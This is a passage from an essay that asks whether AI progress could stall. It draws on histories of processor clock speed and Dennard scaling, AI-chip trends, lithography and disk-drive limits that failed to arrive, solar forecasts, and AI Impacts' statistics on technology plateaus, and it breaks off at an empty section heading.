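In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks draws a different lesson from the same history. He compares early AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the method behind today's AI, to the first engine light and powerful enough for an aeroplane. He likens current AI to the aircraft of 1910, dangerous and crude but about to transform the world. Reaching human-level intelligence, in his analogy, is like reaching the Moon. Improving aeroplanes will never get anyone there, because the trip takes a rocket, which works on different principles.

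Brooks's claim is about the ceiling of the present approach to AI, and he does not predict an early stall. The aircraft speed record was about 110 km/h in 1910 and later rose more than thirtyfold. Brooks expects deep learning to change as thoroughly as aircraft engines did before something else replaces it.

The analogy illustrates that claim without supporting it, and Brooks admits that he held the belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards. Engineers can explain why an aeroplane cannot reach the Moon, because its wings and engines need air and the air runs out. Brooks does not name anything that deep learning needs and would run out of before it reached human level. A reader who commented on his essay also objected that developers can reach many useful abilities one at a time between current AI and human-level AI, whereas nothing useful lies between the atmosphere and the Moon.

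Even if AI needs its equivalent of a rocket, the wait might be shorter than Brooks expects. He thinks human-level AI will remain out of reach "for a long, long time", but astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and only 12 years after the first satellite. Engineers were already developing rockets while aeroplanes were still improving.

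## The clock speed of processors

A processor works in steps timed by an internal clock, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second. Clock speed, which Cegłowski compared with the speed of airliners, rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004 but has risen by only about 60% since. Total computing power kept growing quickly after clock speed stalled, because engineers built chips that do more in each step.

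### From kilohertz to gigahertz

Intel released the first single-chip microprocessor, the 4004, in 1971. *CPU DB*, a 2012 analysis of 790 processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, gives the 4004's maximum clock speed as 740 kilohertz, or 0.74 megahertz (MHz). The other chips in the table are for personal computers.

| Released | Processor | Clock speed (MHz) | Growth per year since the previous row |
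|---|---|---|---|
| November 1971 | Intel 4004 | 0.74 | – |
| August 1981 | Intel 8088, in the first IBM PC | 4.77 | 21% |
| October 1985 | Intel 386 | 16 | 34% |
| March 1993 | Intel Pentium | 66 | 21% |
| March 2000 | Intel Pentium III | 1,000 | 47% |
| November 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3,800 | 33% |
| June 2013 | AMD FX-9590 | 5,000 | 3% |
| March 2024 | Intel Core i9-14900KS | 6,200 | 2% |

Clock speeds grew by an average of 30% a year until 2004. If they had continued to grow at that rate, a chip released in March 2024 would have run at about 570 gigahertz (GHz, or thousands of megahertz). The 6.2 GHz in the last row is apparently still the highest speed advertised for a desktop chip, but the chip reaches it only in short bursts. Its base speed is 3.2 GHz.

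The industry's own planners did not foresee the stall. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, a chart from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, takes its figures for 2001–2016 from a semiconductor roadmap updated in 2002. The roadmap projected clock speeds of nearly 29 GHz in 2016, almost six times what the fastest chips achieved. But Intel's Patrick Gelsinger had warned in 2001 that, if trends continued, within a few years chips would give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor.

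### Dennard scaling

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that reducing a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor would make it switch faster and use less energy. A chip full of these smaller transistors would run no hotter than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

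The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. If a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit into the same area, since 1.4² is about two, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. The table shows the effect on power density, the power used per square millimetre.

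| | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays the same | Voltage and frequency stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | × 1 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power density | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

While voltage fell, each generation of processors could be faster without running hotter. At a fixed voltage, power density doubles every generation if the frequency keeps rising, and grows by 40% even if the frequency stays the same.

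Chipmakers never followed the rules exactly. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the 1990s so that new processors would work with other components, a small case of lock-in. They also raised clock speeds faster than the transistors allowed by dividing the work on each instruction into more, shorter stages, as on an assembly line. The 386 had two stages, and the last main version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without such changes, processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz.

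These choices made chips hotter. From the 386 to the Pentium 4, transistor dimensions shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and frequency rose 200-fold. By the formula above, power density should have risen 200-fold (16 × 200 / 4²). Danowitz and colleagues find that it rose about 32-fold, because designers saved energy in other ways, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. By the time of their study, those savings had stopped growing.

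### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through. An article in ACM Queue compares this to a bad light switch that lets some current through even when it is off. Leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls:

leakage ∝ 10^(−Vₜ/s)

Vₜ is the threshold voltage and s is the reduction in threshold that increases leakage tenfold. The minimum for s is (kT/q) × ln 10, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature in kelvin and q the charge of an electron. This minimum is about 60 millivolts at room temperature, but in practice s is closer to 100 millivolts in a warm chip. Cutting the threshold from 0.35 to 0.25 volts, as Dennard scaling would require in one generation, therefore raises leakage about tenfold. Making the transistor smaller does not lower the minimum, because none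 of the quantities in the formula depends on the transistor's size.

If engineers lowered the supply voltage but kept the threshold fixed, the transistors would switch more slowly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reports that supply voltage hardly fell after the 130-nanometre generation of about 2001. It cites Nose and Sakurai's finding that the best compromise for total power lets leakage reach about 30% of switching power. Much of the leakage in fast chips was therefore deliberate, since a higher threshold would have required a higher supply voltage.

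Leakage through the gate's insulating layer was a second problem. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) notes that it became significant once the layer was fewer than seven atoms thick. Chipmakers solved this in 2007 by switching to materials such as hafnium oxide, which let them use a thicker layer for the same effect. They found no comparable fix for the threshold voltage problem, so supply voltages stayed near one volt.

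As Horowitz and colleagues point out, Dennard noted in 1974 that some voltages could not keep shrinking, so the mechanism behind the stall was in print 30 years before it happened. A forecaster could have combined this with the industry's planned voltages to estimate when trouble would begin.

### Why chipmakers stopped raising the frequency

Horowitz (2014) puts the practical limit on cooling for a desktop processor at around 100 watts, given a fan quiet enough for an office. Intel rated its 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 at 115 watts. In October 2004, Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version it had already announced.

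Near the top of a chip's frequency range, raising the frequency also requires raising the voltage. If the two rise in proportion, power grows with the cube of frequency, so a processor that runs 20% faster uses 73% more power. The energy needed to gain speed had been rising for some time. Horowitz and colleagues analysed a simple circuit in which a small gain in speed took about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

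The same arithmetic made slower chips attractive. A processor running at 80% of its former frequency and voltage uses 51% of the power. Two such processors on one chip use about as much power as the original and can together do 60% more work. Intel and AMD began selling personal-computer chips with two processors, or cores, in 2005. Intel's Core 2 of 2006 ran at no more than 2.93 GHz but was faster than the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 even on one core, because it did more work per tick.

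Transistors could have run faster. Enthusiasts have pushed the Core i9-14900KS to just over 9 GHz by cooling it with liquid helium, which ordinary customers would not pay for. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the slowdown mainly to power and describes further increases as economically questionable. As with hotter steam and faster airliners, cost stopped progress before engineers reached the physical limit on speed, although in this case the cost rose so steeply because of physics.

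### Several cores and Amdahl's law

A second core helps only if a program has work to give it. If a share p of the work can be divided among n cores and the rest must happen in sequence, the program runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, the part of a task that can't be divided among cores limits how much extra cores can speed it up. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes on one core and 90 of those minutes can be divided. On 16 cores it takes 10 + 90/16, or 15.6 minutes, which is 6.4 times as fast. On a thousand cores it takes 10.1 minutes, and no number of cores can bring it below 10.

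Sequential programs have therefore gained much less since 2004. The performance of a single core grew by about 50% a year from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s. Growth then slowed to about 20% a year and later to less, but never stopped. Danowitz and colleagues found that each new design did more work than the last at the same frequency. Some of the improvement came from software. Scores on one program in SPEC, the standard test suite, rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, got better at handling it. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fits a straight line to 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024. Scores rose by about one point a year, so the percentage gain shrank.

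Horowitz observes that processor performance kept rising partly because the industry changed its measure from the speed of one task to the total work done by all the cores. Total work is the right measure for a company that serves millions of web pages, but it hides most of the slowdown for someone waiting for one sequential program to finish.

### Graphics processors and AI

Graphics processors (GPUs) take the parallel approach much further. To display a video game, a chip must calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, and it can calculate most of them independently of each other. In 2007 Nvidia released software that made its GPUs much easier to use for other calculations. By then, gaming had funded years of GPU development, just as aviation had funded the development of the gas turbines later used in power stations.

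Training a neural network suits these chips because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The product of two matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, and each can be calculated independently of the others. Training also has a sequential part, because each round of adjustments to the network must follow the previous one, and the chips must exchange results between rounds. Under Amdahl's law, this sequential part limits how much additional chips can speed up a task of fixed size. But AI developers with more chips usually train a larger model on more data, which adds far more parallel work than sequential work.

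Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, runs at about 1.8 GHz, less than half the clock speed of the 2004 Pentium 4. It can do about 540,000 arithmetic operations per tick, compared with four for the Pentium 4. It can therefore do about 65,000 times as many operations per second, using six times the power. However, its operations are less precise, because they use 16-bit numbers instead of the Pentium 4's 32-bit ones.

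Specialisation explains much of the gain in efficiency. An ordinary processor of about 2008 used some 70 picojoules to carry out an instruction, but adding two whole numbers took only about 0.1 picojoules of that. Most of the rest went on fetching and decoding the instruction and moving the data. A chip built for matrices can start hundreds of multiplications with one instruction, which spreads that overhead over all of them. Google began using such a chip, its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 2015.

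### How fast AI chips are improving

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* that the average performance per dollar of chips sold from 2023 to 2025 rose by 49% a year after inflation (90% interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years. This is close to the rate at which single-core performance grew in its best decades.

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An observer in mid-2024 could have mistaken the gap between two generations for a stall. Growth was much faster over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar also grew about 49% a year between them.

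Both figures use the peak performance that manufacturers specify, which software rarely reaches. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay for them, which makes the chips look cheaper than Nvidia's.

The performance per watt of AI chips improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Perfect Dennard scaling would cut the energy of each switching operation by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7, per generation. With a new generation every two to three years, that is an improvement of 40–65% a year. AI chips are still improving at the bottom of that range, about 20 years after voltage stopped falling. Specialised designs and less precise numbers have replaced much of the gain that used to come from lower voltage.

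Total computing power has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, buyers must be spending about 70% more each year. If performance per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, the chips sold each quarter need about 80% more power than those sold a year earlier.

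The heat problem has therefore moved from the single chip to the whole data centre. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that less than half the power used by an AI data centre goes to the chips, and that cooling takes a significant share of the rest. The limit of around 100 watts applied to one processor cooled by a fan quiet enough for an office, but a company can keep building larger data centres as long as it has the money and electricity.

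### Transistor density

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often confuse it with the growth of clock speed, which stopped keeping pace with transistor counts around 2004. Danowitz and colleagues calculate that in the 25 years after Intel's 386, transistor area shrank by a factor of almost 4,000. The number of transistors on a chip rose 16,000-fold, doubling every 1.8 years, partly because chips also grew larger.

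Transistor density has kept rising since, though more slowly. The 2004 Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors on 112 square millimetres, or about 1.1 million per square millimetre. The 2022 H100 has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. That is an 88-fold increase in 18 years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. The comparison is rough because the two chips do different work, but density has not plateaued as clock speed did. Better lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, made much of the increase possible.

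Some components have shrunk more slowly. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC introduced a 3-nanometre process in 2023, but the memory cells in its main version were no smaller than those in the company's 5-nanometre process of 2020. They shrank again in its 2-nanometre process. These names no longer correspond to any dimension of the transistor. Designers also get round the limits on a single chip by joining several. Nvidia's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100, mostly because it consists of two large chips that work as one.

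Extra transistors are less useful when a chip cannot run them all at once. In 2011 researchers projected that by the 8-nanometre generation more than half of a chip might have to stay off to avoid overheating. Designers responded partly by filling the space with circuits for particular jobs. A phone's processor has separate sections for video, photographs and neural networks, and can turn each one off when it is not needed.

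### Computers that design computers

Computing had a stronger feedback loop than aircraft or power stations did. Engineers use computers to design computers, since nobody could arrange a billion transistors by hand. Faster processors ran better design software, which helped engineers build the next processors. Clock speed stalled anyway, which matters for predictions about AI that helps build AI.

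Horowitz and colleagues describe how some of this software chooses a circuit's transistor sizes, supply voltage and threshold voltage to get the most speed from a given amount of energy. It finds the best compromise between speed and leakage, but it cannot change the law that relates leakage to temperature. Once power became the main constraint, better software could even lead to a lower frequency.

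The loop did more for progress that depended on design. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that, apart from the gains from faster transistors, better processor designs and software improved performance about a hundredfold between the 386 and 2012. They do not separate the effect of design tools from that of human ingenuity, so nobody can tell from their data how much the loop sped up progress. Engineers could move from clock speed to parallel designs because many of their customers wanted more calculations per second and did not care how many clock cycles they took.

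## Limits that were predicted and did not arrive

Clock speed stalled for a reason that Dennard had published 30 years earlier. Experts predicted that the machines that print transistors would soon reach a limit, but the machines have since exceeded it by a factor of about 100. Engineers in the disk-drive industry and forecasters of solar power made similar mistakes.

### Optical lithography

In optical lithography, chipmakers coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and project a pattern of light onto it. Machines of the late 1960s printed features 10 to 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes how experts kept announcing that the method had nearly reached its limits.

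They relied on a standard formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

R = k₁λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the resist, the lens and how well the factory controls the process.

In 1977 experts assumed that k₁ was 1.0 and the largest practical NA was 0.167, and they doubted that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres (nm) would be usable. Under those assumptions, the smallest possible feature was 240/0.167, or about 1,440 nm. They expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over during the 1980s.

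The limit on NA seemed well founded. A wider lens prints finer features but keeps them in focus over a smaller depth:

D = k₂λ / NA²

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus (D) three times the size of the smallest feature (R), to leave a margin for error. Setting D equal to 3R cancels the wavelength and gives a numerical aperture (NA) of k₂/(3k₁), which is 0.167 when k₂ is 0.5 and k₁ is 1. The curved mirrors that focused the light in most machines of the time could not reach a much higher NA either.

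Manufacturers then replaced the mirrors with glass lenses. Nikon and Canon, which entered the industry in the early 1980s with long experience in optics, helped push NA to 0.43. Chipmakers learned to control focus well enough to accept a depth of focus equal to the feature size, which by the same algebra allows an NA of 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control cut k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

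By 1994 the predicted limit had fallen to 200 nm, and at the rate of progress at that time, the industry would reach it in three or four years. In a trade magazine, Resor describes a later roadmap in which 130 nm features would be the last printed by optical lithography. The table shows the results of applying the formula to some of these assumptions and to later machines.

| Case | λ (nm) | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature (nm) |
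|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2,600 |
| Limit predicted in 1977 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| The same with wider lenses | 240 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 560 |
| The same with laboratory resists and control | 240 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 280 |
| 193 nm immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 39 |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 |
| Extreme ultraviolet, wider mirrors | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 |

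In immersion lithography, a film of water lies between the lens and the wafer. The lens's numerical aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the material in that gap, which is 1 for air and about 1.44 for water with 193 nm light. Because 193 nm light has a wavelength of only 134 nm in water, chipmakers dropped the 157 nm light they had been developing as the next step.

Immersion lithography machines print features 37 times finer than the limit predicted in 1977. The shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of only 1.24. The rest came from the two quantities forecasters had held fixed, numerical aperture (a factor of 8.1) and the process factor k₁ (a factor of 3.7).

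Some limits in the formula are firm. For evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25, so no lens using 193 nm light in water could print such lines narrower than about 34 nm. Chipmakers got round this by splitting a pattern between two or more exposures, which costs more.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which factories adopted around 2019, has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light in immersion machines. But glass and air absorb it, so EUV machines use mirrors in a vacuum, and their numerical aperture is only a quarter as large. As a result, the features they print are only three times finer. Resor lists EUV among the technologies meant to replace optical lithography, so one could say the replacement did arrive, about 30 years late.

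The mistaken forecasts were expensive. IBM alone spent more than $1 billion on X-ray lithography, according to Henderson. The first X-ray machines were designed to print features of 1,000 to 1,500 nm, but by 1994 X-ray machines had to reach 100 nm to compete. SemiWiki, a semiconductor-industry site, attributes the failure of X-ray lithography mostly to the false assumption that optical methods would stop at 250 nm. Pease concludes from the electron-beam and X-ray programmes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

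Henderson's study of lithography shows that a correct formula can give the wrong limit. She chose lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, so the study cannot show how often predicted limits turn out to be wrong.

### Disk drives

Clayton Christensen's two-part study of disk drives, published in 1992, compares firms that faced the same supposed limit. Manufacturers used to grind the heads that read and write data on a disk from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. In the 1970s, some engineers concluded that they could not make ferrite heads much finer. IBM introduced heads made from thin metal films in 1979. Other manufacturers kept improving ferrite heads and reached data densities well above those at which the early switchers had abandoned ferrite.

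Christensen's explanation, as Henderson summarises it, is that a firm that expected a component to reach its limit moved money to a competing technology. The old component then stopped improving at that firm, so the prediction seemed to come true. When a component stops improving at one company, the cause may therefore be the company's budget more than a physical limit.

Forecasts also failed because a hard drive's storage density depends on many interacting factors, including the head, the disk's coating, the gap between them, the mechanism that follows the tracks and the code that represents the data. If five such factors each contribute a 15% gain and the gains multiply, density doubles without a large improvement in any one of them.

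Firms that kept improving old components were still vulnerable to some rivals. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (Christensen, 1992) finds that newcomers had the advantage in changing how the parts fit together (the architecture), but not in new components. The small disk drives of the early 1980s would have looked like a step backwards on a graph of storage capacity, and they held too little data for existing customers, but they fitted inside desktop computers.

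Disk drives later faced a limit based on physics. A disk stores each bit in a group of magnetic grains, and heat can flip a grain that is too small. To keep data for years, a grain needs roughly

KV / k_BT > 60

where V is the grain's volume, K measures how strongly its material resists a change of magnetisation, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. In 1997 researchers estimated that this would limit drives to about 40 gigabits per square inch. Drives now exceed 1,000.

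The inequality still holds, but engineers raised K so that they could shrink V. Materials with a higher K are harder to write on, so engineers magnetized the bits perpendicular to the disk surface, which lets the head apply a stronger field. Some recent drives also heat each spot with a laser while writing.

### Solar power

Forecasters also placed the plateau in solar adoption far too early. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects future solar installations in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has plotted these projections against actual installations. He observed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) that the IEA had assumed in every edition since 2002 that the sector would hardly grow or would shrink.

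Other publications and forecasters made the same mistake. The early forecasts in the table come from two PV Tech articles, *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* and *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The outcomes for 2022 and 2024 follow from SolarPower Europe's figures in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. Capacity is in gigawatts (GW).

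| Forecast | Expected additions (GW a year) | Outcome (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie in 2019, for the years to 2024 | 120–125 at most | 595 in 2024 |
| IEA in 2020, for 2020 | Just over 90 | About 135 |
| IEA in 2021, for 2022 | 162 | About 244 |

The IEA has long replied that the scenarios in its *Outlook* are not forecasts. Each one shows what would follow from a set of policies. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the main scenario assumed governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. If governments later do more, installations can exceed the scenario without proving it wrong. Governments did adopt new policies, and the IEA attributed a record increase in its renewables forecast in 2022 partly to them, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two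 years*.

But this defence does not cover the IEA's five-year outlooks, which the agency does call forecasts. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* finds the same pattern in the five-year forecasts for renewable energy as a whole. They consistently showed growth dropping in the first year and then staying at a lower rate, while actual growth increased.

Koomey also found the scenarios inconsistent on costs. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production, yet the main scenario kept additions near 100 GW a year for two decades. If the world starts with 500 GW and adds 100 GW a year for 20 years, cumulative capacity grows fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, so panels become 40–49% cheaper. The scenario implied that buyers would install no more each year despite that fall in price.

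Fatih Birol, now the IEA's executive director, offered other defences. In 2014 he said the agency had "other underlying assumptions" than its critics, according to the trade magazine PES. In 2015, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, he said that 95% of the agency's renewable projections, those for hydropower and wind, had been "on the dot", and that solar was only 0.1% of the global energy mix. Accurate wind projections do not explain the error on solar, and an exponentially growing technology has a small share for most of its early history.

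In 2026, however, solar additions are falling. The IEA expects 547 GW, down 14% from 634 GW in 2025 and the first fall in more than a decade, as Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW. It had forecast 753 GW for 2026 in early 2025, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), so this time the forecast was too high. (Counts of solar capacity vary widely. Estimates for 2025 run from 511 GW in TaiyangNews' *IRENA* to 690 GW in Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026), so only figures from the same series are comparable.)

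China accounts for most of the decline. In 2025 it began requiring solar and wind producers to sell their power on the open market, at far lower prices than before. BloombergNEF expects China to install 37% less in 2026 than in 2025. It also thinks several large markets are becoming saturated, because operators must switch solar plants off more often to avoid overloading the grid. The analytics firm GlobalData blames policy and sees no weakening of solar's fundamentals, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026). The two explanations partly overlap. All solar plants produce most around midday, which lowers the market price at that time, and the Chinese reform exposed producers to that price.

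Nobody knows yet whether this is a plateau. The IEA expects 632 GW of new solar capacity in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 figure, while SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW. Total capacity would grow quickly even under the lower forecast. About 3,000 GW had been installed by the end of 2025, and the IEA forecasts another 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*).

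The IEA long forecast that annual solar installations would stay flat. That may finally be right, but the earlier forecasts were still wrong, since annual installations have grown more than 600-fold from less than 1 GW in 2002. The record doesn't support simple extrapolation either. Astral Codex Ten, which treats the IEA's forecasts as a classic case of a misplaced S-curve, claims that solar grows at the same rate every year, but SolarPower Europe reports that growth slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

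### Tests for a credible limit

The lithography forecasts were wrong even though they used a correct formula, so basing a limit on physics does not make it reliable. Its reliability depends on whether engineers can change the quantities in the formula. The table compares the limits that failed with some that held, taken from earlier sections.

| Limit | What it depends on | What engineers could change | Result |
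|---|---|---|---|
| Printed features of 1,440 nm | Wavelength, lens and k₁ | All three | Failed |
| Disk density of 40 gigabits per square inch | Grain size, material and temperature | Grain size and material | Failed |
| Speed of propeller aircraft | Speed of sound and motion of the blade tips | Very little | Held for propellers, but jets passed it |
| Transistor threshold voltage | Temperature and constants of nature | Temperature, at high cost | Held, but total computing power kept growing |

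A predicted limit is most credible when it depends on quantities that nobody can change within the design. It is less credible when it depends on the best lens or material now available, because a supplier may be working on a better one.

A firm limit on one part may not stop the whole system from improving. Fazlur Khan saved steel in tall towers by moving the bracing to the outside, although the steel itself was no stiffer. Processors became more powerful at a fixed voltage because many tasks could run in parallel. Anyone predicting a stall should therefore identify what users want from the technology and then check whether another part or design could supply it.

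Buyers must also be willing to pay for the workaround. A lithography machine cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and $2–3 million by 1994. An EUV machine today costs around $200 million. Chipmakers paid these prices because halving the width of every feature fits four times as many transistors into the same area. Most airlines would not pay for supersonic aircraft. Prices can also change suddenly, as Chinese solar producers found, so this kind of limit can appear or disappear within a year or two.

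These tests are easier to apply in hindsight. In 1977, lithography experts believed optics was a mature science and lenses would improve little. Companies that already made lenses for other purposes proved them wrong. This suggests asking specialists in each component, as well as experts on the whole machine, before treating any quantity as fixed.

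## How often progress stops, and for how long

A forecaster who cannot identify what would limit a technology can still look at how often progress has stopped in other technologies. The most direct count comes from a 2023 review by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts. Its figures imply that ongoing progress has about a 4% chance of stopping each year (the hazard rate), or an 18% chance of stalling within five years. The Lindy rule, which uses only the age of the trend, gives AI a 42% chance of stalling over the same period.

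### Eleven series

Heninger examined graphs of 11 performance metrics and judged by eye where each one stopped rising. He counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. In the table, a plus sign marks a plateau that was still continuing when the data ended.

| Metric | Period covered | Start of each plateau (length in years) |
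|---|---|---|
| Average fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30+) |
| Average pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Average efficiency of steam power stations | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10+) |
| Record altitude with a crew | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53+) |
| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Record height of structures | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
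| Record superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Record energy of particle accelerators | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Record light intensity | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Capacity of optical fibre times distance | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Record bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

Together, these metrics spent about 45% of the time on a plateau, and half of the plateaus lasted 17 years or less. The two entries for particle accelerators are slowdowns, since the energy record kept rising. Of the other 16 plateaus, 13 ended within the period covered. The remaining three were still under way when their data ended, so the average length is too low. The plateau at steam power stations, for example, lasted for decades after its series ended.

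The stops also cluster in time. Eight of the 18 began between 1933 and 1943, and they affected seven of the nine series running then. The Depression and the Second World War probably caused this cluster, and AI Impacts notes that the war changed research priorities. The data therefore contain less information than 18 unrelated stops would.

Progress after a plateau has often been faster than before it. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. He offers this pattern tentatively and gives computer hardware as an obvious counterexample, since its progress stayed smooth through several changes of technology.

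### Light intensity and superconductors

The record for light intensity rose slowly until 1943, when scientists on the Manhattan Project needed very bright flashes to photograph explosions. They surrounded a high explosive with argon, and the shock wave heated the gas to about 25,000 kelvin, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 kelvin for earlier lamps and flashes. The energy a hot body radiates per square centimetre rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a fivefold increase makes the light about 600 times as intense. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* equates this step to about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

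The record then stood until the first laser in 1960, mainly because few people wanted higher peak intensity. Photographers cared more about convenience and the total amount of light. Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought physicists could have built one around 1930. Light from hot gas has hardly become more intense since the argon flash, but laser light does not come from hot matter, so lasers could reach much higher intensities.

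The second plateau began in 1976 because very intense pulses damaged the materials that amplified them. In 1985 Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou published a solution, which was to stretch each pulse in time, amplify it and then compress it again. A one-joule pulse lasting a trillionth of a second has a power of a trillion watts, but if it is stretched to last a thousand times longer, the amplifier has to withstand only a billion watts. Laboratories took about another decade to break the intensity record. Some of the apparent plateau could also come from gaps in the data. One researcher estimated many of the intensities from indirect evidence, and AI Impacts says nobody else checked those estimates.

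A superconductor carries electricity without resistance when it is colder than a threshold temperature. Physicists discovered the first superconductor in 1911, with a threshold of about 4 kelvin. Many physicists thought that BCS theory, the standard explanation of superconductivity since 1957, ruled out anything much warmer than 30 kelvin. The record was still below 30 when researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin in 1986, and they found another that worked at 93 in 1987. Grace notes that the record was about 125 by 1988.

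Heninger's plateau begins there and ends in 2015, when researchers reported that hydrogen sulphide superconducts at 203 kelvin under about 1.5 million atmospheres of pressure. Hydrogen sulphide seems to be the kind of superconductor that BCS theory describes, so physicists had been wrong to think the theory ruled out such high temperatures.

The plateau lasted longer for superconductors that work at ordinary pressure. Their record temperature stood at 133 kelvin from 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Smash Superconductivity Record at Normal Pressure*. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) broke it, reporting 151 kelvin in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. They squeezed a copper-oxide ceramic, cooled it and quickly released the pressure, which preserved the higher transition temperature it had under pressure.

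Whether there was a plateau depends partly on how you draw the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* fits a straight line from 1986 to 2015 and finds a rise of 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 before. Heninger finds a 27-year standstill within the same period. Both are accurate, because a jump at each end can produce a steep average even with almost no progress in between.

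### Steps or smooth curves

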